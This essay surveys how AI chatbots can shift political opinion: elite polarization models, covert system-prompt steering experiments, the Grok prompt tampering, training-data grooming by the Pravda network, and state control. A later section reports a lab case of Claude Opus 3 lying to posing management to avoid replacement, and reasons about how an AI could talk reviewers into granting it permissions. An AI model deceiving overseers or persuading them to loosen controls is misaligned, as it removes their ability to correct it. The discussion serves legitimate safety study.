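Kunievsky calls this a "polarization pull". With a single elite and a long future, opinion never moves away from an even split and tends towards it over time. The elite favours this because a divided public is cheap to steer in either direction, and the shift is faster when persuasion is cheaper. "Polarization" here means only that people are evenly divided on one question, not that they hate one another or hold extreme views.

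The result depends on the elite expecting to change its mind. An oil company that will always oppose a carbon tax gains nothing from keeping the public divided, and would rather have a safe majority against the tax. The model also assumes that opinion doesn't move back after the elite shifts it, but in experiments most of AI's effect faded within months. If opinion tends to return to where it was, an elite would have to keep persuading people to hold it near 50%, and preparing years in advance would make less sense.

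Kunievsky also models two elites that take turns in power and always want opposite policies. An even split in public opinion is then risky for whoever governs, because the rival can easily take advantage of it. Suppose *k* is 25 and 65% of people support the government's policy. When the rival takes over, it can spend 0.56 to reverse the policy and gain a benefit of 1. If the government first spends 0.06 to raise support to 70%, reversing the policy would cost the rival 1, as much as it would gain. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-locks", and they give a government a reason to build broad agreement.

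Cheaper persuasion makes these locks harder to maintain. When *k* is 100, 60% support is enough to deter the rival. At 25 it takes 70%, and at 4 it takes unanimity. Below 4 no majority is safe, because even moving half the population costs less than the benefit. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long contest, high costs can preserve broad agreement, while low costs push opinion back towards an even split. At intermediate costs, the outcome depends on where opinion starts and how likely each elite is to change its mind.

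If the model is roughly right, a second powerful persuader protects the public less as persuasion gets cheaper. Broad agreement also isn't necessarily good for people if a government has manufactured it to limit what its successor can do. The model doesn't specify the elites' motives, so it covers both a government that wants to help people and one that wants to enrich its friends.

### Wealth and the need for public support

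Jackson and Woolley worry that AI could let the very rich do without the majority support that Kunievsky's elites still need. On the view they describe, wealthy people accept democracy, and the taxes that come with it, partly because they need educated workers. Those workers can bargain for a larger share of what they produce, especially through trade unions. If AI can replace them, they lose that bargaining power and more of the income goes to whoever owns the machines. Elections might continue, but their results would matter less and less.

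Jackson and Woolley cite research showing that economic inequality strongly predicts democratic decline, even in old democracies. They fear that inequality will weaken democracy, and that a weaker democracy will then do less to reduce inequality. They think these dangers are years or decades away, and that governments can avoid them through taxes, labour laws and more careful use of AI.

This danger is different from control of public argument, and in one way it reduces the motive for such control, because nobody needs to spend money persuading people whose support no longer matters. But voters could still tax or regulate the owners of AI companies for a time before that, and persuasion would be most valuable to the owners then. For example, a referendum on taxing AI profits would give them a strong reason to influence voters, and they would already own the chatbots that many of those voters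 use to look up the arguments.

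## Control over what chatbots say

A company can change what its chatbot tells millions of people by editing a few lines of the system prompt. On 14 May 2025 somebody did this to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. For a few hours Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

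xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted the change had bypassed its review process. Grok told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the topic. Chatbots can invent explanations for their behaviour, but xAI's statement confirms that there was an instruction. SpaceDaily notes that Musk had previously accused South Africa's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", though that doesn't show that he knew about the change.

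xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and monitor its answers around the clock. It had given the same explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). In July Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed another instruction. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, says in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. An operator can therefore change a chatbot's answers easily without being sure what the new answers will be.

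Grok's behaviour in May was easy to notice because the chatbot raised the subject everywhere. Covert steering, in which an operator secretly instructs or trains a chatbot to push users towards a view, would require the chatbot to wait for a natural opening and then say little.

### Eight weeks of covert steering

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice conversations, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for the next eight weeks:

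- 1,106 people kept the ordinary chatbot.
- 1,422 people had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody whether or not they work.
- 632 people kept the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

The hidden instruction allowed the chatbot to include one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation, and only if the conversation had already touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or poverty. Velez and colleagues chose the issue because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it comes up naturally in everyday conversations about money and work.

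| | Eight weeks of covert steering | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (could be chance) | 21 |

The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw a mention. That share would have been higher if the researchers had not intervened. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers put an economics story at the top of everyone's daily news digest and suggested conversations about money and the economy.

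The other reason is that brief mentions are weak. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. If only those people changed their minds, the average effect on them was

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

which is about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. If the mentions had worked as well as an open conversation, the overall effect would have been 0.36 × 0.51, or about 0.18. Weakness therefore reduced the effect more than rarity did. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. People whose earlier conversations suggested they would provide many openings met more than twice as many arguments as those with few, but they were no more persuaded.

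Timing explains part of the tenfold difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the covert mentions were weeks old by then. They had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. If the open conversation's effect had faded as quickly as GPT-4o's did in the *Science* study, about 0.14 standard deviations would have remained after a month, which is still four times the covert effect.

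The chatbot also followed its instructions unevenly. The two instructions differed only in which side they supported, but mentions against basic income often began by acknowledging its benefits. The covert effect was 0.057 standard deviations when the chatbot argued for basic income and 0.022 when it argued against it. The difference probably isn't because supporters were harder to persuade, since the open conversation moved them more than it moved opponents.

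Even a small effect could matter in a close election. If ten million voters used a steered chatbot, a one-percentage-point change would be 100,000 votes. But the confidence interval for that change runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more familiar or divisive issues.

### When users raise the subject themselves

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would need overt persuasion to change many minds, but another of their tests suggests that this conclusion is too strong. During the four weeks before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they instructed to present social media positively to some people and to give the others a balanced view. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

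That is about five times the covert effect on basic income, although the issues differ and the comparison is rough. Users couldn't see the instruction in either case. The main difference is that everyone in the social media test talked about the subject the chatbot was steering them on. An operator who waits for people to ask about politics may therefore be able to influence them without telling them.

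How often people ask chatbots about politics has become easier to measure. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* uses data from April and May 2026, when politics was about as common a subject as home furnishing. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from late September, and Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) covers Election Day.

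| When in 2026 | Subject | Share of US conversations with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Politics and public records | about 0.5% |
| Late September | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Late September | Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Election Day | Elections or voting | over 5% |
| Election Day | Politics, broadly defined | about 10% |

Conversations about elections became about ten times as common in the run-up to the vote. A yearly average would not show this increase, which comes when a persuasive effect has the least time to fade before people vote.

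A small share of conversations can also involve a large share of people. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 80 in eight weeks. If each has a 0.51% chance of being about an election, the chance that at least one is would be

1 − 0.9949⁸⁰ ≈ 34%.

The true figure is probably lower, because people who follow politics closely are likely to account for many of these conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit by researchers at Princeton, reports survey estimates that between 8% and 40% of American adults use AI for election information, depending on the question.

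Most people want information rather than a recommendation. In late September, users asked for advice on whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. Velez and colleagues add that people who raise politics with a chatbot tend to be politically engaged, and that such people's opinions are usually hard to change.

That is less reassuring in contests that get little news coverage. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Somebody who has always voted for the same party may have no opinion about two candidates for county judge, and a chatbot's answer may be all she reads about them.

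Even in a well-known race, a voter may want tactical advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude for strategic options to keep a Republican out of the final round of the Los Angeles mayoral election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than another candidate, Nithya Raman. Nothing suggests that Anthropic wanted Bass to win, but an operator with a favourite could have used the voter's request to influence her choice.

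### Whether users would notice

On a five-point scale, people with the covertly steered chatbot rated it 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for bias. They were also 0.14 points less willing to keep using it, and less willing to recommend it to a friend. Velez and colleagues think this would discourage companies from steering users, since losing users means losing money.

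The differences are small, though, and the steered group trusted the chatbot about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. But the researchers paid everyone who had at least ten conversations a week, so people had a reason to keep using the chatbot even if it annoyed them. Participants also knew from the start that they might see persuasive content, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary users.

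Suspicion can make a chatbot less persuasive as well as less popular. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT argue against people's misconceptions about economics. Some people first read material suggesting that ChatGPT was politically biased, such as a reminder that Sam Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people saw it as biased. An operator caught biasing its chatbot could therefore lose influence over the users who stay, even on subjects where the chatbot is honest.

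But a user can have a vague impression of bias without knowing what her chatbot is doing. If she finds it slightly preachy about basic income, she may assume that all chatbots are like that and never compare it with another.

### Political lean without instructions

Chatbots can also influence people's politics when nobody has told them to. Potter and colleagues raised this possibility in *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), an early study of language models' political leanings and their influence on voters. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people had spoken conversations with a language model. Every version of the model, including a "non-directive" one, changed opinions compared with a control group. The non-directive version had a larger effect on people who initially disagreed with the model.

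The direction of such influence depends on the model's positions. Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. The models looked moderate overall, but only because strongly partisan positions on different topics cancelled out. A test that averages across topics could therefore rate a model as moderate even if it is far to the left on one issue and far to the right on another. Voters who discussed a policy with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards its position. People who followed the news or knew language models well were no less affected.

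People who move towards a model's position may have learned something true, so the shift doesn't prove that the model misled them. The influence could still be important if the most popular models share a position, because their effects would add up rather than partly cancel out, as those of rival campaigns do.

Developers can change a model's political lean, whether or not they intended the model to have one. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports that several families of models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones. Further training on different political material could substantially alter this pattern. A company could use such training to make its chatbot fairer, or to give it a new bias that would not appear in any system prompt.

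The political lean of a chatbot's answer also depends on who asks. In the last days before the midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users in five states send the same election questions from their own accounts, with the chatbot's memory on and off. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The difference seemed to come from emphasis, since tone and sources hardly changed. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

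In these preliminary results, memory gives Democrats slightly more Democratic answers and Republicans slightly more Republican ones. This may reinforce their opinions without helping either party overall, whereas an operator covertly steering users would push everyone towards the same candidate.

### Other ways to steer a chatbot

Velez and colleagues tested only one way of steering a chatbot, a restrained instruction in its system prompt. Post-training might be more effective. It increased persuasiveness by up to 51% in the *Science* study, but the same increase would raise the covert effect only from 0.034 to about 0.05 standard deviations. Post-training would matter more if it also taught the chatbot to find more opportunities to persuade or to make a stronger case in a few words.

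An operator could also influence users by choosing which sources its chatbot uses. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same question about each of the 35 Senate races for 18 days before the midterms (*Inside AI's election news diet*). Most pairs of models shared less than a tenth of their sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, while more than half of Claude's were to news, Wikipedia and polls. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers but for candidates' positions in only 6%.

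These differences may be unintentional and don't show bias towards a party, but they show how much an operator could change without altering the chatbot's tone or making it argue. Voters will learn who is likely to win if the chatbot mostly discusses polls, and what the candidates would do if it discusses policies. An operator could also make its chatbot search less often for newspapers that criticise a favoured candidate, and each answer would still cite real articles.

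Steering by omission, as in the one-sided brief on tram lines, could be harder to notice than a stray argument. A resident might notice an odd sentence about trams in a conversation about cooking, but if she doesn't know that the line would stop outside the hospital, she has no reason to ask about it. A chatbot could also refuse to write a leaflet in favour of the tram while agreeing to write one against it. The resident would notice the refusal but might take it for a general rule about politics unless she also asked for a leaflet against the tram.

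Covert steering leaves evidence in a chatbot's answers, as Velez and colleagues point out, so outsiders could detect a change by repeatedly asking the same questions. But to find an omission, they would need to know what a complete answer contains. They would have more chances to spot general steering towards the left or right than steering on one policy, because general steering would affect answers on many subjects.

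Years of use could also have effects that did not appear in the eight-week experiment. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was growing, which is some evidence against a slow build-up. But people's trust in the chatbot had risen during the first four weeks, and someone who has relied on the same assistant for five years may question it less. The volunteers were also unusual, since fewer than one in a thousand of the invited voters signed up.

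### Outsiders who plant content

People who don't run a chatbot can try to change its answers by changing the text it draws on. Schroeder and colleagues describe the "Pravda" network, a pro-Kremlin operation that copies articles across hundreds of websites. The sites are awkward to use and get few human visitors, which suggests that they are meant mainly for the software that collects text for language models. If developers train new models on that text, the models may learn the network's claims. This tactic is known as "LLM grooming".

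The network's design is good evidence of what its operators want, but it doesn't show how often chatbots repeat their claims. That probably depends on how many other web pages cover the same subject. If 5,000 independent pages discuss a war and the network adds 500, it supplies about 9% of the total. If only five independent pages discuss an obscure official, adding 500 would give the network 99%. These shares don't predict what a chatbot will say, because developers can remove copies and exclude unreliable sites, but they do suggest that false claims about obscure subjects are easier to plant.

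Planting text in training data is slow, because the text has no effect until a developer uses it to train a new model. Web search is faster, because anyone who can get a page into a chatbot's search results can influence its current answers. Chatbots have to search for recent election news, since their training ends well before polling day.

*The New York Times* reported in July 2026 that politicians were trying to change what chatbots say about them. Writing web pages so that chatbots will use them is called generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the older practice of trying to rank higher on Google. Candidates' own websites made up almost a fifth of GPT's citations in Miyazaki and Thompson's study, so a campaign may be able to influence GPT's answers by rewriting its site.

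Much of this is harmless. A candidate's website is a sensible place to look up her policies, and if she explains them clearly, voters get better answers. The risk is that a chatbot will repeat her description of her record in its own neutral voice. Readers may not check which sentences came from her campaign, and the chatbot's operator may not know, so an honest company can pass on someone else's propaganda.

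### States that control chatbots

State media could influence chatbots in much the same way without trying to. In a country where the government controls most news outlets, most of the local news available to train a model will give the government's version of events. A model that a foreign company trains on text in that country's language could pick up the same slant, and would then pass it on to people elsewhere who speak the language.

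A government that controls how a model is developed could also choose the training data, require certain answers and forbid others. A student who asks about a banned protest might get a refusal, or a fluent history of that year that omits the protest. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* is generally sceptical about AI's power to change opinion, but it lists state control among the areas where the effects are likely to be greatest, because governments could build their preferred account of events into the technology.

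Elected governments can put pressure on companies too. In 2025 the Trump administration campaigned against what it called "woke AI". Fortune (2025) reports that, as the campaign intensified, Anthropic publicised its efforts to make Claude treat competing political views with equal depth. Equal treatment is a reasonable aim whoever asks for it, but a government that can punish companies for bias also has some power to decide what counts as bias. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may keep its chatbot from giving answers that officials would dislike.

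The commercial argument against covert steering is much weaker under state control. In the experiment, users who found the chatbot biased were slightly less willing to keep using it, which would worry a company with competitors. If the government allows only one chatbot, or makes every permitted chatbot give the same answers, users can't switch to a better one. Some could download a foreign open-weight model and run it at home, but they would need a suitable computer and would first have to suspect that something was missing from the chatbot's answers.

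## Influence that no person directs

A government may dictate a chatbot's answers, or a company may secretly steer its users, because it wants people to believe something. Two other accounts of the danger involve no such government or company. In one, an AI system has its own aims and persuades the people who decide what happens to it. In the other, millions of people get their arguments and summaries from a few similar systems, so their views grow alike and they get worse at arguing, without any person or AI system intending it.

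### AI systems that argue for themselves

An AI system can have an aim without wanting anything, in the sense that its behaviour keeps pushing towards some outcome, as a chess program's moves push towards checkmate. If that outcome conflicts with what its developers or users intended, researchers call the system misaligned. The argument that such a system might talk people into leaving it alone starts with how developers train AI:

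1. Developers train AI partly on people's reactions to its answers.
2. It is easier to find out whether an answer convinced somebody than whether it was correct. Anyone can say that they were convinced, but checking a diagnosis takes a doctor.
3. Training therefore tends to make AI better at convincing people than at being right, even if nobody wants a persuasive product.
4. People ask AI for advice on more and more subjects, including how to use and regulate AI.
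5. A misaligned system could then avoid correction by convincing people that it doesn't need any.

Data for training a persuader would be easy to collect. Paying people $20 an hour, $100 million would fund 30 million ten-minute conversations, each ending with a question about whether the person has changed her mind. Persuasion also needs little long-term planning, because a conversation is over in minutes. An AI could therefore become a dangerous persuader before it could run a company.

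The fading of persuasive effects might not protect people either. If a system persuades someone to trust it above other sources, she will keep coming back, and each conversation can renew its influence on her other opinions. Suppose each monthly conversation moves her opinion by 10 points, and 60% of the accumulated shift fades before the next one. Eventually, her opinion would be about 17 points from its starting point just after each conversation, and about 7 points from it just before the next. This assumes that the effects of repeated conversations add up, which is still an open question.

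*Artificial Influence* extends the worry from one user to a whole society. If AI systems became more persuasive than 99% of people and spread without regulation, machines might hold most of society's persuasive power. People's beliefs would closely follow the machines' output, which would depend either on the few people who run the machines, as in the concentration account, or on whatever the machines' training happened to reward. For example, a shopping assistant rewarded for sales might encourage beliefs that make its users more profitable or easier to predict. Companies have a reason to stop their AI from telling obvious lies, because customers notice them, but less reason to stop plausible ones.

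Burtell and Woodside's best support for this is a simulation. Researchers at Berkeley modelled users of a recommender system, software that chooses which videos or posts to show. The simulated users' preferences changed differently from how they would have changed naturally. It was unclear whether this happens to real users.

The step from "more persuasive than 99% of people" to "most of society's persuasive power" is also doubtful. A mediocre persuader who has lunch with a colleague every day may influence her more than a brilliant chatbot she seldom opens. McKenna doubts that AI will ever be vastly more persuasive than people, because humans evolved to look for signs that someone is untrustworthy. But participants in the contest with expert persuaders hardly noticed false claims, and an assistant that has given good advice about recipes and tax forms for a year shows few signs of being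 untrustworthy.

### Evidence and conjecture

Bengio and colleagues include persuasion among seven capabilities that could contribute to loss of control, meaning that AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. They add that the system would also need a tendency to use its capabilities against people's intentions, and an environment that gave it the opportunity.

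An experiment described by Bengio and colleagues supports step 3 of the argument. AI systems that received feedback on their answers learned to persuade human evaluators that the answers were right, but did not get more of them right. A system can learn to do this without any hidden aim if its reward measures the wrong thing.

The evidence that AI will mislead people to protect itself is more limited. Researchers told Claude Opus 3, an older Anthropic model, to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that its operators would shut it down. When someone posing as management asked what had happened to the replacement model, Claude considered playing dumb in its written reasoning, then replied that it believed it was the replacement. This shows that a model can deceive its overseers, but the researchers had supplied both the goal and the instruction to defend it. Claude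 also lied about which model it was rather than arguing that it should be kept running.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI showed such behaviour only in rudimentary forms in the laboratory, where it usually failed in basic ways or got caught. That judgement may already be out of date. They report that the length of the tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and at that rate the tasks would be 2.7 times as long by December.

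It is still conjecture that AI systems will develop lasting aims that conflict with ours, use persuasion to pursue them, and succeed with people who know what they are dealing with. In the persuasion experiments described so far, no AI argued for its own survival to someone who could shut it down, so a 13-point shift on housing policy is weak evidence of whether an engineer would leave a suspicious system running.

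Such a system wouldn't need to persuade many people, though. Suppose it has a 2% chance of talking any one reviewer into giving it extra permissions, and any of 50 reviewers can do so. The chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

If the reviewers instead work in 25 pairs and both members of a pair must agree, the chance falls to about 1%, assuming the two decide independently. If the argument that convinces one usually convinces the other, the second signature adds little protection.

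An AI could also gain support from the public. Bengio and colleagues suggest that as people become more attached to AI systems, some may try to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons. Blake Lemoine's belief that LaMDA was sentient shows that a chatbot can inspire this kind of concern without anyone intending it. A companion chatbot that told its users it was afraid of a new safety law might turn many of them against the law. But it might say this because it was imitating stories about frightened robots, or because its maker disliked the law, so the plea alone wouldn't show that the chatbot had an aim of its own.

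### The Millian Argument

The other account doesn't require AI to have aims. McKenna calls one version the Millian Argument, after Mill's point about knowing both sides of a question. Few people can do that for every question, but on any given one they can usually rely on someone who has. A resident who supports the tram without having read the plans is relying on an engineer, a journalist or an opponent who has read them.

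Books and computers changed how people store information, but somebody still had to read a lot of it to produce a useful summary. Language models can now do that reading. One model can summarise 200 pages of tram plans that no resident has read, and another can turn the summary into a speech. If this became normal, a society might have plenty of arguments that nobody understood. People would repeat what Mill called "dead dogmas", opinions they can state but not defend, and might eventually lose the ability to construct and assess arguments.

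This future is easy to imagine, but McKenna asks why people would stop arguing just because a machine can do it too. Without a step-by-step answer, McKenna finds the argument somewhat alarmist. McKenna fully accepts that being able to summarise huge amounts of information in minutes is a massive change, and compares us to people when writing began, who couldn't have predicted its effects.

One possible answer to McKenna's question is that people lose skills they stop practising. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after three months of using it. In another study, of 666 people, those who used AI tools more rated their own critical thinking lower. This evidence is weaker because people who dislike hard thinking may use more AI. Neither study measured skill at arguing, and Bengio and colleagues call the possible effects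 on society highly speculative.

### Does writing with AI change opinions?

People often work out what they think while they write, so writing is a good place to look for these effects. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people whether social media is good for society. People whose writing assistant was biased towards one answer were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that answer as people who wrote without AI. Bengio and colleagues report that beliefs shifted by 13 percentage points and that fewer than 30% of participants detected the bias.

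Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, found a similar effect in two experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 12.5% of the scale's range, which is about as much as a persuasive conversation achieves. Warning people about the bias made no meaningful difference.

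Opinions shifted even when people didn't accept the suggested text, probably because they had still spent time thinking about it. *Reactive Writers* (2026), whose analysis included logs from 1,291 writing sessions, found that people writing with an opinionated assistant spent less effort on recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the AI's.

But the researchers deliberately biased these assistants, so the results are better evidence for the danger of covert steering than for influence that nobody directs. To test for undirected influence, researchers need to study ordinary assistants.

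In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them access to an ordinary chatbot, which 27 used heavily. Essays that took no side were 68.9% more common among the heavy users than among people without AI. The heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

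The researchers randomised access to the chatbot, but not how much people used it. People with no firm view about money may have been the most willing to let a chatbot write their essay. A fairer comparison would include everyone who had access. If the light users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group, the increase across all 55 would be about 34%, which could easily be chance in a study this small. A neutral essay also doesn't show that its writer's own view became neutral.

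### Similar texts and similar views

A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues does not depend on who chooses to use AI. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, students wrote 86 essays about self-driving cars and revised them after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the original drafts and the same feedback to three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then compared the students' and models' revisions using software that places texts with similar meanings close together.

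The students made small revisions that moved their essays in many directions, while the models made larger ones that moved the essays in the same direction, to a region where no student's essay had been. This happened to some extent even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. After a "grammar" edit, the essay said the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages, but still concluded that America wasn't ready for the cars.

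Some of this similarity is probably in style, because the models also removed many pronouns and personal stories, and software that compares meanings may pick up such changes. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, summarises similar evidence from earlier research. Access to AI ideas made individual stories better but more alike. In an analysis of 880,000 texts, AI made the writing more uniform while the core content stayed the same. If that is the usual pattern, public debate may become duller without losing any opinions.

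People do little to restore their own voice in text that AI writes for them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults had AI write paragraphs expressing their political opinions, and could edit each one until it reflected what they thought. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in minor ways. Some were no doubt happy with the result, but any slant the models shared would mostly have remained in the text.

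Evidence from peer review suggests the effects can go beyond style. Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of the same papers at a 2026 machine-learning conference, where 21% of reviews were AI-generated. The AI reviews gave scores a point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. Reviewers who broke the rules by using AI may have been more lenient anyway, but their reviews still affected which research the conference rewarded.

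If people move part of the way towards the same AI's view, their opinions become less varied. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, and changed their answer in about 33% of trials when an AI disagreed, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. Suppose a town's opinions of its tram average 50 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 25, and everybody moves a fifth of the way towards a chatbot's position of 60. The average rises only to 52, but the standard deviation falls to 20, which a poll reporting only the average would not show.

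Competition between chatbots might not help much. If half the town used a chatbot with a view at 40 and the other half used one at 60, the average would stay at 50, but the standard deviation would still fall to about 20. Opinions would stay more varied if each chatbot leaned towards its user's view, though flattery causes other problems.

Less variety isn't always bad. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on everyday decisions, chatbots brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, perhaps because both learned something. If residents disagree about the tram only because half of them have the wrong price, they should end up agreeing once a chatbot corrects them. Less variety does harm when they all adopt the same mistake, or when a good minority argument disappears because no chatbot mentions it.

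### Could any evidence refute these accounts?

An obvious objection to the account of misaligned AI is that it can explain any behaviour. If a model argues against being shut down, that counts as evidence that it has an aim of its own, and if it accepts shutdown calmly, it may be hiding that aim.

Researchers could test a more specific prediction by asking a model to brief a committee on whether to shut down an AI system. The system would be the model itself in half the cases and a rival with the same record in the other half. The account gains support if the model leaves out more of the case for shutdown when writing about itself, and if committees then shut it down less often. It loses support if no such difference appears as models become more capable. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence if the model knew it was being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models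 are beginning to recognise tests, so briefs from real decisions would be better evidence.

Those who argue that similarity is growing also need to state in advance what they expect to find. Abdulhai and colleagues found more neutral essays about money, but the edited essays about cars tended to become more favourable to the technology. If a move to the middle and a move to one side both count as support for the account, it is hard to see what result would fail to support it.

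A better test would randomly assign people to write with or without AI help for a year. Everyone would then state their opinions and the best arguments on each side without using AI. If the account is right, the AI users' opinions would vary less, they would give fewer different arguments as a group, and they would understand the opposing case less well. If opinions follow a normal distribution, about 700 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in the standard deviation. It would count against the account if the groups did equally well or differed only in writing style. The AI users might even do better, since a chatbot can explain the other side in seconds.

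The hard part would be keeping the groups separate. People without AI would still read their neighbours' AI-written posts and hear arguments that came from chatbots, so both groups might change together. Comparing whole schools or towns would reduce this problem but would require far more participants.

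## How each account changes what counts as the main threat

Suppose a region is about to hold a referendum on a tram network. The company that hopes to build it pays for a chatbot, which talks to two million voters in the month before the vote. The chatbot begins every conversation by saying that it is an AI and that the tram company is paying for it. Everything it says is true, and it makes the same case to everyone, but it leaves out the arguments against trams. A bus company that opposes the network has just as much money and can hire the same model on the same terms.

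The campaign would cost about $7.4 million at the $3.68 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid to find people through adverts. If it had the lasting 5-point effect they found, it would gain 100,000 supporters.

None of the accounts gives a strong reason to object. Voters know whose chatbot it is, so they can treat its arguments as they would a defence lawyer's. Someone who worries about scale might regret that two rich companies take up so much of voters' attention that a local cycling group goes unheard. Someone who worries about concentration might ask whether the model's developer has made it argue better for trams than for buses.

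Changing one fact at a time changes who objects:

| Version of the campaign | Misinformation | Manipulation | Personalisation | Scale | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | None | None, if voters allow for the bias | None | Mild | Mild |
| Some of the claims are false | Strong | Strong, if the company knows | None | Mild | Mild |
| The company hides that it is paying | Strong, if the chatbot seems neutral | Strong | None | Mild | Moderate |
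| Each voter hears different promises | Strong, if the company can't keep them | Depends on the promises | Strong | Mild | Mild |
| The bus company can't afford a chatbot | None | None, if voters allow for the bias | None | Strong | Strong |

The version with false claims could easily happen by accident. At the average rate in Hackenburg and colleagues' *Science* study, two million conversations would contain about 1.8 million inaccurate claims, even if the company had told the chatbot to be truthful.

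The tram company's conversations are the same whether or not the bus company can afford a chatbot. If it can't, a regulator could read all two million of the tram company's conversations and find nothing wrong, because the problem is that the bus company has no chatbot to hold another two million.

The account of undirected influence would apply if there were no campaign. Voters might ask their usual assistants about the trams and hear mostly the case in favour because the assistants happened to rely on similar sources, and nobody would have broken a campaigning rule.

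### What to measure and whom to hold responsible

Each account also points to a different harm, and so to a different measurement and remedy:

| Account | What suffers | What to measure | Who is mainly responsible | A remedy that fits | A remedy that misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Accurate beliefs | How many people see and believe false claims | Whoever makes or spreads them | Corrections | Limits on spending |
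| Manipulation | People's control over their own decisions | Whether people are still persuaded once they know the aim and method | Whoever instructs the chatbot | Disclosing the aim and method | Fact-checking |
| Personalisation | Privacy, and opponents' chance to reply | How much the messages differ between people | Whoever holds the personal data | A public archive of messages | A label that only the recipient sees |
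| Scale | Fair access to attention, and knowledge of what others think | How many separate people are behind the messages, and how many they reach | Operators of fake accounts, and platforms | Finding coordinated accounts | Making each message more accurate |
| Concentration | The range of arguments people meet | Each actor's share of conversations and audiences | Developers, platforms and the richest campaigns | Audits, competition and wider access | Labelling text as AI-written |
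| Undirected influence | Variety of opinion, and skill at arguing | How opinions and skills change over years of use | Developers, who choose what training rewards | Long trials of ordinary assistants | Punishing propagandists |

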